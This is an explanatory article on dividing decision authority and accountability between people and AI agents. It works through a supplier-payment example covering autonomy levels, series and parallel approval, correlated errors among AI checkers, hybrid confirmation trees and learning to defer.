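# Allocating Decision Responsibility Between Humans and AI Agents in Collaborative Teams

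## What is being divided: authority, responsibility and accountability

Allocating decision responsibility in a team means determining who may put a decision into effect, who has to get it right, and who answers for it afterwards. Organisations have long split these among people. In many companies, for example, the employee who requests a payment cannot also release it. Some teams now include AI agents that propose decisions, or check or approve other members' proposals, so software does part of the work and sometimes has part of the power to decide. Research on the subject comes mostly from human factors (the study of how people work with machines) and computer science, with some from ethics and law.

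In a company team that pays suppliers, an invoice for €48,000 arrives and a purchasing clerk proposes to pay it. An AI agent compares the invoice with the purchase order, the delivery note and the bank details on file, and reports whether the payment looks sound. A manager then accepts or rejects it. The clerk is the proposer, the agent is the checker, and the manager is the approver, the member whose consent a proposal needs before it takes effect. The point where the payment waits for the manager's answer is an approval gate. A person or an AI agent could fill any of these roles. For example, an agent could draft the payment from the company's inbox, a bookkeeper could check it, and a second agent could approve any payment under €500.

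*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an AI agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and acts in an environment. For the payment team, the environment is the accounting system, the mailbox and perhaps the bank's interface. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the agent's working cycle as gathering context, acting and observing the outcome. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) adds that an agent differs from a chat assistant because it changes the state of other systems. If a chatbot misreads an invoice, it gives a wrong answer, but an agent that makes the same mistake can leave a wrong entry in the ledger that later decisions rely on.

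*Decision authority* is the recognised power to make a decision take effect or to stop it. The manager has this authority, but whether the checking agent has any depends on the set-up. If its warning merely appears on the manager's screen, the agent only advises. If the warning freezes the payment until someone clears it, the agent can stop a payment but not release one. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) use a taxonomy from psychology that similarly distinguishes advising someone without authority over them from managing them. Their review of 53 experimental papers found five different kinds of team labelled "human-AI team", and they question whether results carry over from one kind to another. An experiment in which a person and an AI play a video game side by side may therefore reveal little about the payment team, where each member must act before the next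 one can.

*Responsibility* can mean a team member's duty, before the event, to get a decision right, or the member's share in the outcome afterwards. *Accountability* is the obligation to explain a decision to others and to bear consequences for it. *Liability* is narrower, a legal duty to compensate for harm or to accept a penalty.

Suppose a fraudster, posing as a genuine supplier, emails the clerk new bank details. The clerk updates the supplier file and proposes the payment. The agent compares the invoice with the file, finds that they match and reports no problem. The manager accepts within seconds, and the money goes to the fraudster. The manager had the authority to approve the payment. The agent had the duty to compare bank details, in the sense that the company had given it that task. The clerk, the manager and whoever let the agent rely on a record that the clerk can edit all share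 in the outcome. The head of finance, who never saw the payment, has to explain it to the board. The company probably still owes the supplier €48,000, and it may try to recover some of the loss from the agent's developer. The think tank interface argues that responsibility should move towards developers as agents become more autonomous and their users lose control, much as the UK's Automated Vehicles Act moves liability away from a car's occupant. Some philosophers fear that such cases create a responsibility gap, in which a harm seems to call for a responsible party but nobody can fairly be held responsible.

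A chart of who does which task would not have shown most of this. *Function Allocation for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Waterson, Baber and colleagues, 2025) proposes that designers also map "decision points", where a team member has a choice of action, and "responsibility points", where members identify the consequences of their decisions. The manager's acceptance was an obvious decision point. The clerk's edit to the supplier file was also a decision point, but nobody had marked it as a responsibility point.

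### From lists of abilities to levels of automation

Early work on dividing labour between people and machines mainly compared their abilities. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), a research plan for American air traffic control by Fitts and nine other psychologists, lists eleven. Humans appeared to surpass the machines of the time in six: detecting faint signals, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Machines were ahead in the other five: speed and force, routine work, brief storage followed by complete erasure, deduction and calculation, and doing many things at once. The psychologists warned that they could not foresee what later machines would do, and several of the six human advantages are now doubtful.

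Their advice on monitoring has held up better. They argued that people grow inattentive when they watch a machine through long quiet stretches, and that anyone who must take over in an emergency needs to have been following events since before it began. They concluded that machines should generally monitor people. The chairman of the committee behind the report conceded in his foreword that readers might dispute this, and called for experiments to settle it. The payment team follows the advice when software checks the clerk's proposal, but goes against it when a person then monitors the software. Fitts and his colleagues also held that, other things being equal, the best-informed person should decide, close to where the information arises, but a manager who sees only a green tick may be the worst-informed member of the team.

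*Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) explains that the list, read literally, recommends automating whatever machines do better and leaving people the rest. The paper defends the list as a simple theory that captures performance as the main driving force behind automation. It also records the objections that the list is static, ignores the organisation around the task, and treats people and machines as interchangeable parts with fixed strengths. Critics call that last assumption the "substitution myth". They argue that a machine that takes over a task also changes the work people still do, often in ways nobody planned.

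Later schemes addressed how far to automate a task. Researchers trace the best-known scale of automation, which has ten levels, to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of the remote control of underwater vehicles. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists all the levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. It offers a complete set of options at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 upwards it acts first. It always informs the human afterwards at level 7, does so only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the human altogether.

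The step from level 5 to level 6 matters a good deal to an approver because it changes what happens when they don't respond. A manager can stop a payment at either level. Level 5 is an ordinary approval gate, so every payment waits if the manager is off sick. At level 6, a payment goes out at five o'clock unless the manager objects, so every payment would go through during the same absence.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the scale by stage of work. De Winter and Dodou list the stages as acquiring information, analysing it, making the decision and carrying it out. A system can have a different level of automation at each stage. The checking agent might collect and compare documents without human help, only suggest a decision, and have no access to the bank.

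### Five roles for the user, and what one scale leaves out

Feng and colleagues instead distinguish five levels of autonomy by the user's role. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The last column of the table below gives an example of each level for the payment team.

| User's role | How the work divides | Control the user must have | In the payment team |
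|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | The agent acts only on the user's command or approval | The clerk asks the agent to find a purchase order |
| Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks | Either can hand work to the other, and both see progress | The clerk takes the odd invoices and the agent the rest |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no | The agent asks which suppliers matter most when cash is short |
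| Approver | The agent works alone until something blocks it or a step is consequential | Requests for approval, on conditions the user can set | The agent prepares payments and waits for consent above €5,000 |
| Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read the logs | An emergency off-switch | The agent pays, and the manager reads the log on Friday |

The framework's main argument is that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has less autonomy than a simple one that runs unattended. Someone in the company therefore chose the agent's level of autonomy and could have chosen another. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts the five roles and requires stricter controls as autonomy rises.

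Feng and colleagues have two concerns about the approver role. Users who have little else to do with an agent may start to approve its actions without looking, and the agent may fail to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval. They judge that an agent that can earn revenue by itself and one that needs a simple approval first carry similar risks in practice. We therefore learn little from knowing that an agent needs approval until we also know what the approver does.

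Level numbers also mean little without the name of the scale. At Level 5, the human approves the system's action on Sheridan and Verplank's scale but only observes on Feng and colleagues' scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and scales, notes that on one scale only fully autonomous AI counts as an "agent", although most systems now called agents are not fully autonomous.

Gao and colleagues summarise a deeper objection from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. On a single scale, more automation must mean less human control. Shneiderman considers this oversimplified and potentially dangerous, and puts automation and human control on separate axes. The payment agent could match every invoice unaided while the manager sets the spending limits, can freeze any supplier and can call a payment back within a day. A single scale cannot represent this arrangement, which is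 high on both axes.

The five roles also describe only the relation between an agent and its user, whom Feng and colleagues define as the human or AI that issues the initial request. If the clerk sends the invoice to the checking agent, the clerk is the user. The roles then leave out the manager, who holds the authority, and the head of finance, who will have to explain a bad payment.

### When authority moves and accountability stays

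*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) examines what this omission means for people at work. The researchers interviewed 16 workers in the United States, six in healthcare, five in finance and five in jobs where software scheduled or steered the work. Each had used a decision-support system for at least three months. The interviews took place at the workplace and lasted about an hour and a half, and the workers demonstrated how they used the system. For each case, the researchers asked who issued the consequential decision, who could contest it, who had to explain it and who absorbed the consequences when it went wrong. They found three roles for the AI.

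In healthcare, the AI assisted by flagging anomalies or suggesting diagnoses. The clinician kept both the authority to make the final decision and accountability for it. Clinicians wanted help verifying the AI's output, such as a warning that a scan differed from the system's training data.

In finance, the AI was an arbiter. Automated underwriting systems approved or refused loans, and bank staff told customers the result. "Even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it," one banker told the interviewers. A loan officer could not explain why one of two friends in very similar situations got a loan and the other did not. Two branch managers recalled bankruptcies that followed a natural disaster or trouble with medical insurance. They thought the system had overlooked what mattered in these cases, but it gave them few ways to record the circumstances or change the result.

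In the third and least obvious role, manager, the AI's output became the expected course of action. At one chain, someone came in every week to check that the crew were following the scheduling system. A recruiting director faced no such inspection and was formally free to disagree with the software's recommendation, but said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending."

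Lee and colleagues call this pattern accountability-authority asymmetry, meaning that workers remain accountable for outcomes over which authority has shifted, partly or fully, to the AI. A plainer name is *authority–accountability mismatch*, where someone answers for decisions that another person or system in fact makes. This includes cases like the recruiting director's, where the formal authority never moved.

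The study is good evidence that the mismatch occurs and of how the people involved experience it, but it does not show how common the mismatch is. The researchers chose the three domains for their contrast, and role and domain largely coincide in the sample. Every arbiter was a loan system, so the bankers' troubles may come partly from lending itself. The researchers did not interview the executives who had bought the systems or the customers affected by the results. Some of the software may also have been much simpler than an AI agent, since the study counted rule-based programs as decision-support systems.

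The three roles still fit the payment team well. Formally, the checking agent is an assistant, because the manager decides. But suppose the manager has to write a justification for rejecting a payment the agent has cleared, and doesn't have to for accepting one. The agent has then moved towards the manager role, even though its software and permissions haven't changed. If the company then lets the agent block payments by itself, the agent becomes an arbiter, and the clerk has to handle complaints from suppliers.

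Lee and colleagues want organisations to settle such things before deployment by asking where the AI will fit in the chain of decisions, where accountability for its output will fall, and what the people at those points will need. The clerk would need a reason for the block that the supplier can understand and act on, and a way to get a mistaken block lifted. The manager would need to be able to refuse a cleared payment without having to justify that decision more than an acceptance.

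## How the order of approvals changes the errors a team makes

Suppose the company lets both the checking agent and the manager accept or reject a payment. It must then decide how to combine their decisions. In *series approval* every approver must accept, and in *parallel approval* one acceptance is enough. The choice changes which mistakes the team makes, even if neither member gets better or worse at checking.

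The standard model comes from *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986). In it, members of an organisation judge projects and sometimes reject good ones or accept bad ones. Sah and Stiglitz called the series arrangement a hierarchy and the parallel one a polyarchy, and examined how members' errors combine in each. For the payment team, a *wrongful acceptance* lets a bad payment through and a *wrongful rejection* stops a good one.

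Suppose, using invented figures, that a manager accepts 90% of good payments and 20% of bad ones, and that the AI accepts 90% of good payments and 10% of bad ones. Let p₁ be the chance that the manager accepts a payment of a given kind, and p₂ the chance that the AI does. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so that knowing the manager's verdict on a bad payment would not help predict the AI's.

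Series approval then accepts a payment with probability p₁p₂, which is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, for good payments and 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%, for bad ones. Parallel approval stops a payment only if both reject it, so it accepts with probability 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which is 99% for good payments and 28% for bad ones.

The company could also ask a second person to settle disagreements between the manager and the AI. A bad payment then gets through if the manager and the AI both accept it (2%), or if they disagree (26%) and the second person accepts it (20% of those cases), for a total of 7.2%. By the same calculation, 97.2% of good payments get through. This arrangement makes fewer errors of both kinds than the AI working alone, but it takes up a second person's time.

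None of these figures depends on who goes first, because p₁p₂ equals p₂p₁. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) noted in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* that a hierarchy accepts the same projects as a committee that must be unanimous, but that the sequence changes the cost of evaluating them. Say the company handles 10,000 payments a year, of which 100 are bad. If the AI goes first, the manager reads only the 8,920 payments it accepts under series approval, or only the 1,080 it rejects under parallel approval. Parallel approval with the AI first saves the manager the most reading, but it lets through 28% of the bad payments.

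### Weighing the two kinds of error

Over that year, series approval stops 1,881 good payments and lets 2 bad ones through, while parallel approval stops 99 good payments and lets 28 bad ones through. Requiring both acceptances therefore prevents 26 bad payments but causes 1,782 more wrongful rejections. This is worthwhile if a bad payment costs more than about 69 times as much as a wrongful rejection (1,782 divided by 26).

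If a bad payment loses the whole €48,000, series approval beats parallel approval as long as a wrongful rejection costs less than about €700. Most wrongful rejections lead only to a few emails and a late payment, so series approval usually seems the better of the two. When the tie-break is included as a third option, and leaving aside the second person's time, series approval is the cheapest only if a wrongful rejection costs less than about €156. The tie-break is cheapest from there to about €5,600, and parallel approval is cheapest above that. A wrongful rejection could cost more than €5,600 if, say, the supplier stops deliveries to a factory.

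The share of bad payments matters as much as the costs. If five payments in a hundred were bad instead of one, series approval would beat parallel approval once a bad payment cost 13 times as much as a wrongful rejection.

Changing a company's approval rule changes its appetite for risk, even if its members' own attitudes to risk stay the same. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (Csaszar and Eklund, 2026) works out what preferences an organisation would appear to have if an outsider saw only its decisions. If every member must approve a project, the organisation behaves roughly as if it valued the project at the lowest value any member gives it, which makes it more averse to risk than its members. If one approval is enough, it behaves roughly as if it used the highest value, and seeks risk.

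### When both checkers miss the same payment

So far the errors have been independent, which is a lot to ask of two checkers who read the same invoice and consult the same records. *Correlated errors* are mistakes that two checkers tend to make on the same cases. For two yes-or-no verdicts, the correlation ρ is the amount by which joint acceptance exceeds p₁p₂, divided by the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Rearranging gives the chance that both accept:

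p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For a bad payment, the square root is √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 0.12. A correlation of 0.5 adds half of that, 0.06, to the original 0.02. Series approval therefore lets through 8% of bad payments instead of 2%.

The AI alone would let through 10% of bad payments. If the manager's errors are independent of the AI's, the manager catches four out of five of the bad payments the AI misses. At a correlation of 0.5, the manager catches one in five, even though the manager's overall error rate is the same. The table uses the same correlation for good and bad payments.

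| Arrangement | Good accepted, independent errors | Bad accepted, independent errors | Good accepted, correlation 0.5 | Bad accepted, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 90% | 20% | 90% | 20% |
| AI alone | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Series approval | 81% | 2% | 85.5% | 8% |
| Parallel approval | 99% | 28% | 94.5% | 22% |
| Second person settles disagreements | 97.2% | 7.2% | 93.6% | 10.8% |

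The last row is optimistic because it assumes that the second person's errors stay independent of everyone else's. Even under that assumption, the tie-break now lets through slightly more bad payments than the AI alone.

Correlation between the AI's and the manager's errors makes each arrangement behave more like a single checker. Series approval then stops fewer good payments, but it also gives a company much less protection against bad ones. With independent errors, adding the manager's approval to the AI's is worthwhile if a bad payment costs more than about 111 times as much as a wrongful rejection, ignoring the manager's time. At a correlation of 0.5, the threshold rises to about 223 times.

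### Where correlated errors come from

One cause of correlated errors is shared information. In the fraud described earlier, anyone who compared the invoice with the altered supplier file would have accepted the payment. Suppose that 8% of bad payments arrive with a file altered like this and both checkers always accept them, while their errors on all other payments are independent and their overall acceptance rates are the same as before. Series approval then lets through about 8.3% of bad payments, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.52. This can happen even if neither checker copies the other and they think differently. A third checker who reads the same file would hardly help, but calling the supplier on a number from an old contract would.

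AI models can also share errors because they have learned from similar material. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. Models from the same developer agreed more often on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. The 60% does not apply directly to payments, because two checkers that can only accept or reject will always give the same verdict when both are wrong. The relevant measure for payments is how often both checkers are wrong at once.

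Two studies measured how strongly the errors of AI judges correlate. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.39 between pairs of judges, ranging from 0.16 to 0.60. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about a thousand items, whereas fewer than one such item would have been expected if their errors were independent. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 AI judges to check product labels for online shops, found an average correlation of 0.36.

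Both convert the correlation ρ among n judges into a number of "effective votes", n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which is the number of independent judges whose average would be as reliable as the panel's. Nine judges counted as about 2.2 votes, and 21 counted as about 2.6. The larger panel still outperformed each of its members, so the extra judges helped, but far less than their number suggests.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 from comparing the forecasts of three companies' models on 568 questions about future events. These correlations measure something different from the earlier results, so they aren't necessarily more alarming. Some of the correlation comes from the unpredictability of the world, because an event that surprises everyone pushes every sensible forecaster's error in the same direction. The study suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning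 on human feedback and similar architecture as causes, but doesn't separate their effects.

The evidence that a checker from a different developer helps is mixed. In *SynthAVE* the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, though some of its judges differed only in their prompts, which would raise the within-family figure. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer agreed more often, but only by a few percentage points. The study of AI committees discussed below found no clear difference. Switching developers is an easy precaution, but the company would have to measure the joint errors to know whether it had worked.

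Asking the same model again helps even less. In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) separates a judge's chance variation, which is different each time, from lasting bias, which affects every case. Averaging several judges' scores reduces the chance variation but leaves any bias they share. In Arbuzov's model, twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9 reduce bias only about as well as 1.1 independent ones, while the chance variation in their average falls to 29% of a single evaluator's. Arbuzov also points out that a judge who sits at two stages brings the same bias to both. If one model drafts the company's payments and a copy of it checks them, the check is weakest on the mistakes the model is most likely to make. Kim and colleagues observed a related effect when they used models to grade other models. The grader marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given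 that answer itself.

### Why checkers should answer before they see each other's verdicts

A company can make two checkers' errors correlated by showing one the other's verdict. In *exposed review*, the manager sees the AI's approval before deciding. In *blind review*, the manager records a judgment before seeing the AI's verdict, though both checkers can see the evidence.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model of this kind of dependence, in which a follower copies a leader's verdict with some probability and otherwise judges alone. If the AI leads and the manager copies it half the time, copying alone passes half of the bad payments that the AI accepts. The manager also accepts a fifth of the remaining half on independent judgment, which brings the total to 60%. Since the AI accepts 10% of bad payments, series approval lets through 6%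 of them, three times as many as blind review.

Yet the manager alone now accepts 15% of bad payments instead of 20%, because half the manager's verdicts come from the AI, which is the better checker. A company that scored its approvers one at a time would conclude that showing them the AI's verdict had worked. The team also accepts more good payments, 85.5% instead of 81%. But if the company added the manager to catch bad payments the AI misses, the manager should judge each payment before seeing the AI's verdict.

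Blind review takes longer because the manager must examine each payment from scratch. It also doesn't prevent errors caused by an altered supplier file or a shared gap in training. A compromise is to record the manager's first verdict, then show the manager the AI's verdict and log any change. The log would show how often the manager switches and whether switching improves the decisions, and the first verdicts would let the company estimate the correlation.

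### The hybrid confirmation tree

The tie-break in the worked example follows a procedure that Berger and colleagues call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and a machine judge a case independently. If they agree, their verdict is final, and if they disagree, a second person decides. The natural comparison is a majority vote among people, in which two people judge every case and a third breaks ties. The tree needs a second person only when the first disagrees with the machine, while the majority vote always needs at least two people.

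Berger and colleagues give formulas for the accuracy of both procedures when errors are independent. If each person has accuracy h and the machine has accuracy m, the tree's accuracy minus the human majority's is 2h(1 − h)(m − h). The tree is therefore more accurate than the human majority exactly when the machine is more accurate than each person.

Outperforming the machine is harder. The tree departs from the machine's verdict only when both people contradict it, so it is more accurate than the machine only if the people are right more often in those cases. That requires m to be below h²/(h² + (1 − h)²). If people are right 70% of the time, the tree outperforms both the machine alone and the human majority when the machine's accuracy is between 70% and about 84%. Below that range, the human majority is the better choice, and above it, people's overrides do more harm than good. Correlated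 errors narrow the range. When people's errors correlate strongly both with each other's and with the machine's, Berger and colleagues find no such range.

They tested the tree on six existing datasets: two on skin cancer, two on geopolitical forecasting, one on deepfake videos and one on whether defendants would be rearrested. The skin cancer sets contain the verdicts of 157 and 145 dermatologists on 100 images each. In most of the others, the verdicts came from members of the public recruited online. The researchers combined the recorded verdicts of pairs of people with a machine's verdict on the same case and worked out what the tree would have decided.

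The tree was more accurate than a three-person majority in all six datasets, by margins ranging from 2.3 percentage points for rearrests to 10.4 for one of the skin cancer sets. It also needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But the machine alone was more accurate than the tree in all six. The model predicts this ranking, with the tree between the human majority and the machine, for the correlations measured in each dataset.

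On accuracy alone, these results favour leaving people out. Berger and colleagues argue for keeping them because of legal requirements, public trust, and the risk that a machine fails in ways nobody foresaw. The machines were also modest. One was a formula with two inputs, age and number of prior offences, and the only large language model was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024. With a stronger machine, the tree would beat the human majority by more, and probably also trail the machine alone by more. No real team used the procedure, so the study does not show how people would behave if they knew that a machine was judging the same case and a colleague might overrule them.

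The result on correlation is more encouraging for mixed teams. After correcting for chance, people agreed with one another more than with the machine in five of the six datasets. In the sixth, the rearrest data, the difference was slight and went the other way. The judgments of a person and an AI may therefore be less correlated than those of two people, or of two of the AI judges described above.

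The tree also lets the company adjust the team's errors without changing the procedure, by making the AI stricter or more lenient. If the AI accepted everything, a payment would go through whenever either person accepted it, as in parallel approval by two people. If the AI rejected everything, both people would have to accept, as in series approval. Settings in between give results between these extremes.

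### Does a person always approve the result?

Berger and colleagues write that "a human always approves the final decision", and that this guarantees human agency and accountability. The first claim is literally true. The result matches the manager's verdict when the manager and the AI agree, and the second person's verdict when they disagree, so a payment can go out only if at least one of the people consulted has approved it.

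Whenever the two people would disagree about a payment, the AI decides the outcome, even though a person's name is on the decision. For example, the manager might accept a payment that the second person would reject. If the AI also accepts it, the payment goes out without the second person seeing it. If the AI rejects it, the second person is called in and rejects it too. The AI's choice also determines the outcome when the two people's views are reversed. With the figures used here, two people would disagree on 18% of good payments and 32% of bad ones.

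The guarantee also covers only a person's verdict, not whether they checked the payment. If the manager accepts everything, the AI's acceptance is enough to release a payment, and the second person sees only the payments that the AI rejects. The tree then works as parallel approval, and 28% of bad payments get through, each with at least one human approval on record. A later section describes experiments on how often people approve without checking.

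The inference from approval to accountability is even weaker. The manager votes without knowing whether the vote will be final, and may have rejected a payment that the AI and a colleague then released. To hold anyone accountable for the result, the company would need to record all the verdicts and their order, and decide beforehand whether the first or the second person has to explain a payment they disagreed on. Otherwise the tree can leave the manager explaining decisions that the AI's vote settled, which is the mismatch between authority and accountability described earlier.

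### Committees of AI agents

A company could replace the single checking agent with several and require some number of them to accept. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) extends Sah and Stiglitz's model to such committees, which accept a proposal if at least k of their n members accept it. In series approval k equals n, in parallel approval k is 1, and a majority vote lies in between.

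Li and Hai collected 174,384 accept-or-reject votes from 28 language models on 1,557 cases. Each vote was on whether evidence supported a claim, whether a mathematical solution or a computer program was correct, or whether an answer was true or a popular misconception. Each model voted four times on every case, once with randomness turned off and three times with some randomness. Li and Hai knew the right answer to every case, so they could measure errors on good and bad proposals separately.

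They report *latent* correlations, which are larger than the ordinary ones used so far. Each checker is assumed to give a case a hidden score and accept it if the score falls on the right side of a cut-off. The latent correlation is the correlation between the checkers' hidden scores. Among models from different families whose parameters are publicly available, it averaged about 0.58 on good proposals and 0.60 on bad ones. For two checkers with the acceptance rates in the worked example, a latent correlation of 0.60 on bad payments corresponds to an ordinary one of about 0.33, close to the 0.36 and 0.39 that the studies of AI judges measured directly. Series approval would then let through about 6% of bad payments.

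Repeated votes by the same model were nearly identical, with a median latent correlation of 1.00, so taking the majority of three brought almost no improvement.

Correlated errors also limit how much a larger committee can improve decisions. Sah and Stiglitz argued in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) that enough fallible checkers, suitably arranged, could decide perfectly, with cost as the only obstacle. This holds when errors are independent. In Li and Hai's model, if each member is right with probability p and the latent correlation is ρ, a majority committee's error rate falls only to Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ) as the committee grows, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If members are right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, an infinite committee would still be wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one member. In the real votes, going from 3 members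 to 25 reduced losses on three of the four tasks and slightly increased them in mathematics, where many of the smaller models were close to guessing.

The two averages, 0.58 and 0.60, are almost equal, but individual pairs of models often had quite different correlations on good and bad proposals. These differences affect how strongly a unanimous vote supports a proposal. Suppose the members all miss the same kind of bad payment. They approve a payment of that kind unanimously, whereas a good payment often draws an objection from one member. In one of Li and Hai's calculated examples, with nine members, acceptance by all nine is weaker evidence that a proposal is good than acceptance by eight. They derive this from the model and don't report how often it happened among the real committees, so it gives a company reason to check what its unanimous mistakes have in common, but not to distrust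 unanimity in general.

Li and Hai looked for the best threshold by weighting the two kinds of error by their severity and by how common bad proposals are. They chose thresholds using half of the cases and tested them on the other half. Simple majority voting had a loss of 60.25, where lower is better. Choosing the threshold by severity while assuming independent errors reduced the loss to 52.50, and including the measured correlations reduced it to 50.77. The correlations changed the chosen threshold in about 41% of cases, but roughly four-fifths of the improvement came from taking severity into account. As in the payment example, the more serious a wrongful acceptance is relative to a wrongful rejection, the more members should have to agree.

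A company that can do only one of these things should therefore start with the costs. It probably knows roughly what a bad payment and a delayed one cost, whereas correlations are hard to estimate. Li and Hai had hundreds of cases with known answers, about half of them bad, but the payment team has perhaps 100 bad payments a year and may never discover some of those it accepted. On 100 bad payments, independent errors would produce 2 joint mistakes, and errors with a correlation of 0.5 would produce 8.

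The models in Li and Hai's study also had to answer in one word, without reasoning through the case first. When Li and Hai repeated the votes and allowed step-by-step reasoning, the estimated correlation on bad proposals fell in all four tasks for eleven openly available models, though the drop in mathematics could have been due to chance. For the eight leading commercial models, they could make this comparison on only two tasks and found no clear change on either.

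## Which cases go to a person, and who has the last word

A manager who reviews every payment spends most of the day on payments that are fine. The company could instead let the AI decide most payments alone and send the rest to the manager. A *routing rule* determines which cases the AI decides and which go to a person.

### When a person's time is worth its cost

Suppose a wrong decision about a payment would lose an amount L. The AI gets a share a of such payments wrong, the manager gets a share h wrong, and the manager's time costs c per payment. The expected loss is aL if the AI decides, and hL + c if the manager does. The payment should therefore go to the manager when

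L(a − h) > c

In words, the loss at stake times the reduction in the chance of error must exceed the cost of the person's time.

Suppose the AI gets 4% of payments wrong, the manager gets 2% wrong, and a review costs €15 (all invented figures). With €1,000 at stake, the manager prevents an expected loss of €20, which is more than the review costs, so the manager decides. With €500 at stake, the manager prevents only €10, so the AI decides. The break-even point is €750. The formula assumes that wrongly accepting a payment costs as much as wrongly rejecting one. If the costs differ, the company has to add up the expected cost of both errors for each decider and compare the totals.

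The error rates should be those for the kind of payment being decided, because averages can mislead. Suppose nine payments in ten are routine, and the AI and the manager each get 1% of those wrong. On the unusual ones, the AI gets 31% wrong and the manager 11%. The overall rates are still 4% and 2%, but now the manager should review no routine payments, whatever their size, and every unusual one with more than €75 at stake.

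Less is at stake if the company can undo a mistake. If it expects to recover 30% of a mistaken €1,000 payment, only €700 is at risk and the AI should decide. The expected recovery has to account for mistakes that nobody notices in time. In the bank-details fraud described earlier, the company might have been able to recall the money the same afternoon, but it would probably have learned of the fraud weeks later, when the real supplier complained. Holding a payment is usually easier to undo than releasing one, which is a reason to let the AI hold payments more freely than it releases them.

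The AI's error rate is an estimate. Suppose the company thinks that 1% and 7% are equally likely. The average is still 4%, so the rule gives the same answer for any single payment. Over a year, though, the difference between the two rates is large. At 1% the AI is better than the manager and no payment should go to a person, while at 7% every payment with more than €300 at stake should. The company therefore has good reason to send the manager a random sample of payments, including small ones. In a sample of 100, it would expect about one AI error if the rate is 1% and about seven if it is 7%. Until it knows the rate, a company that could not absorb a run of bad payments might reasonably assume 7%.

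### Learning to defer

In *learning to defer*, developers train a system to identify the cases a person would handle better. Older systems with a "reject option", which date back to the 1950s, abstained when their confidence was low. Abstaining helps only if the person who takes over would handle the case better.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, supplied a training method on which much later work builds. For each past case, the training data contain the details, the right answer and the answer a person gave. A payment checker would have three possible outputs (accept, reject and defer), with probabilities q that add up to 1. Its training loss on one case is

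−log q(right answer) − m · log q(defer)

where m is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. Training therefore always pushes up the right answer, and pushes up "defer" only in cases the person got right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the system hands over a case exactly when the person is at least as likely to be right as the AI's best answer. This is the routing rule with equal stakes and free human time, so a company would still have to add the stakes and the cost of review.

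The method can fail when the cases change. A system that meets an unfamiliar kind of case tends to put it in a familiar category, often with high confidence. *A²C* (Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2024) puts a separate filter in front of the AI to recognise familiar cases and hand over the rest. In simulations with categories new to the AI, handing over to a simulated expert raised accuracy from 37% to 65% on one set of images, but only from 33% to 35% on a set of network-intrusion records. For cases that the expert doesn't know either, which could easily include a new type of invoice fraud, the framework adds a third mode in which the person and the AI investigate together. The simulated scores for joint investigation were much higher, at 81% and 96%, but they depend on what the researchers let the simulated participants know.

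Poorly calibrated confidence is a more ordinary problem. A system is *calibrated* if it is right in 98% of the cases where it reports 98% confidence. Suppose the checking agent reports 98% but is right only 90% of the time. Its apparent error rate is 2%, the same as the manager's, so the rule never sends these payments to the manager. At the true error rate of 10%, the manager should see every payment with more than about €190 at stake. A company can correct the confidence figures if it has enough past cases with known answers.

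Most of these systems treat the human reviewer as equally reliable all day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulated people who warm up, peak and then tire as they receive more cases. On one image task, the simulated person started at 70–90% accuracy and could sink to 40–50%, while the AI stayed at 65%. Sending the person a case makes them worse at the next one, so the system has to save them for the cases where they help most. Training keeps the share of cases sent to people within set limits by raising a penalty whenever the share is too high.

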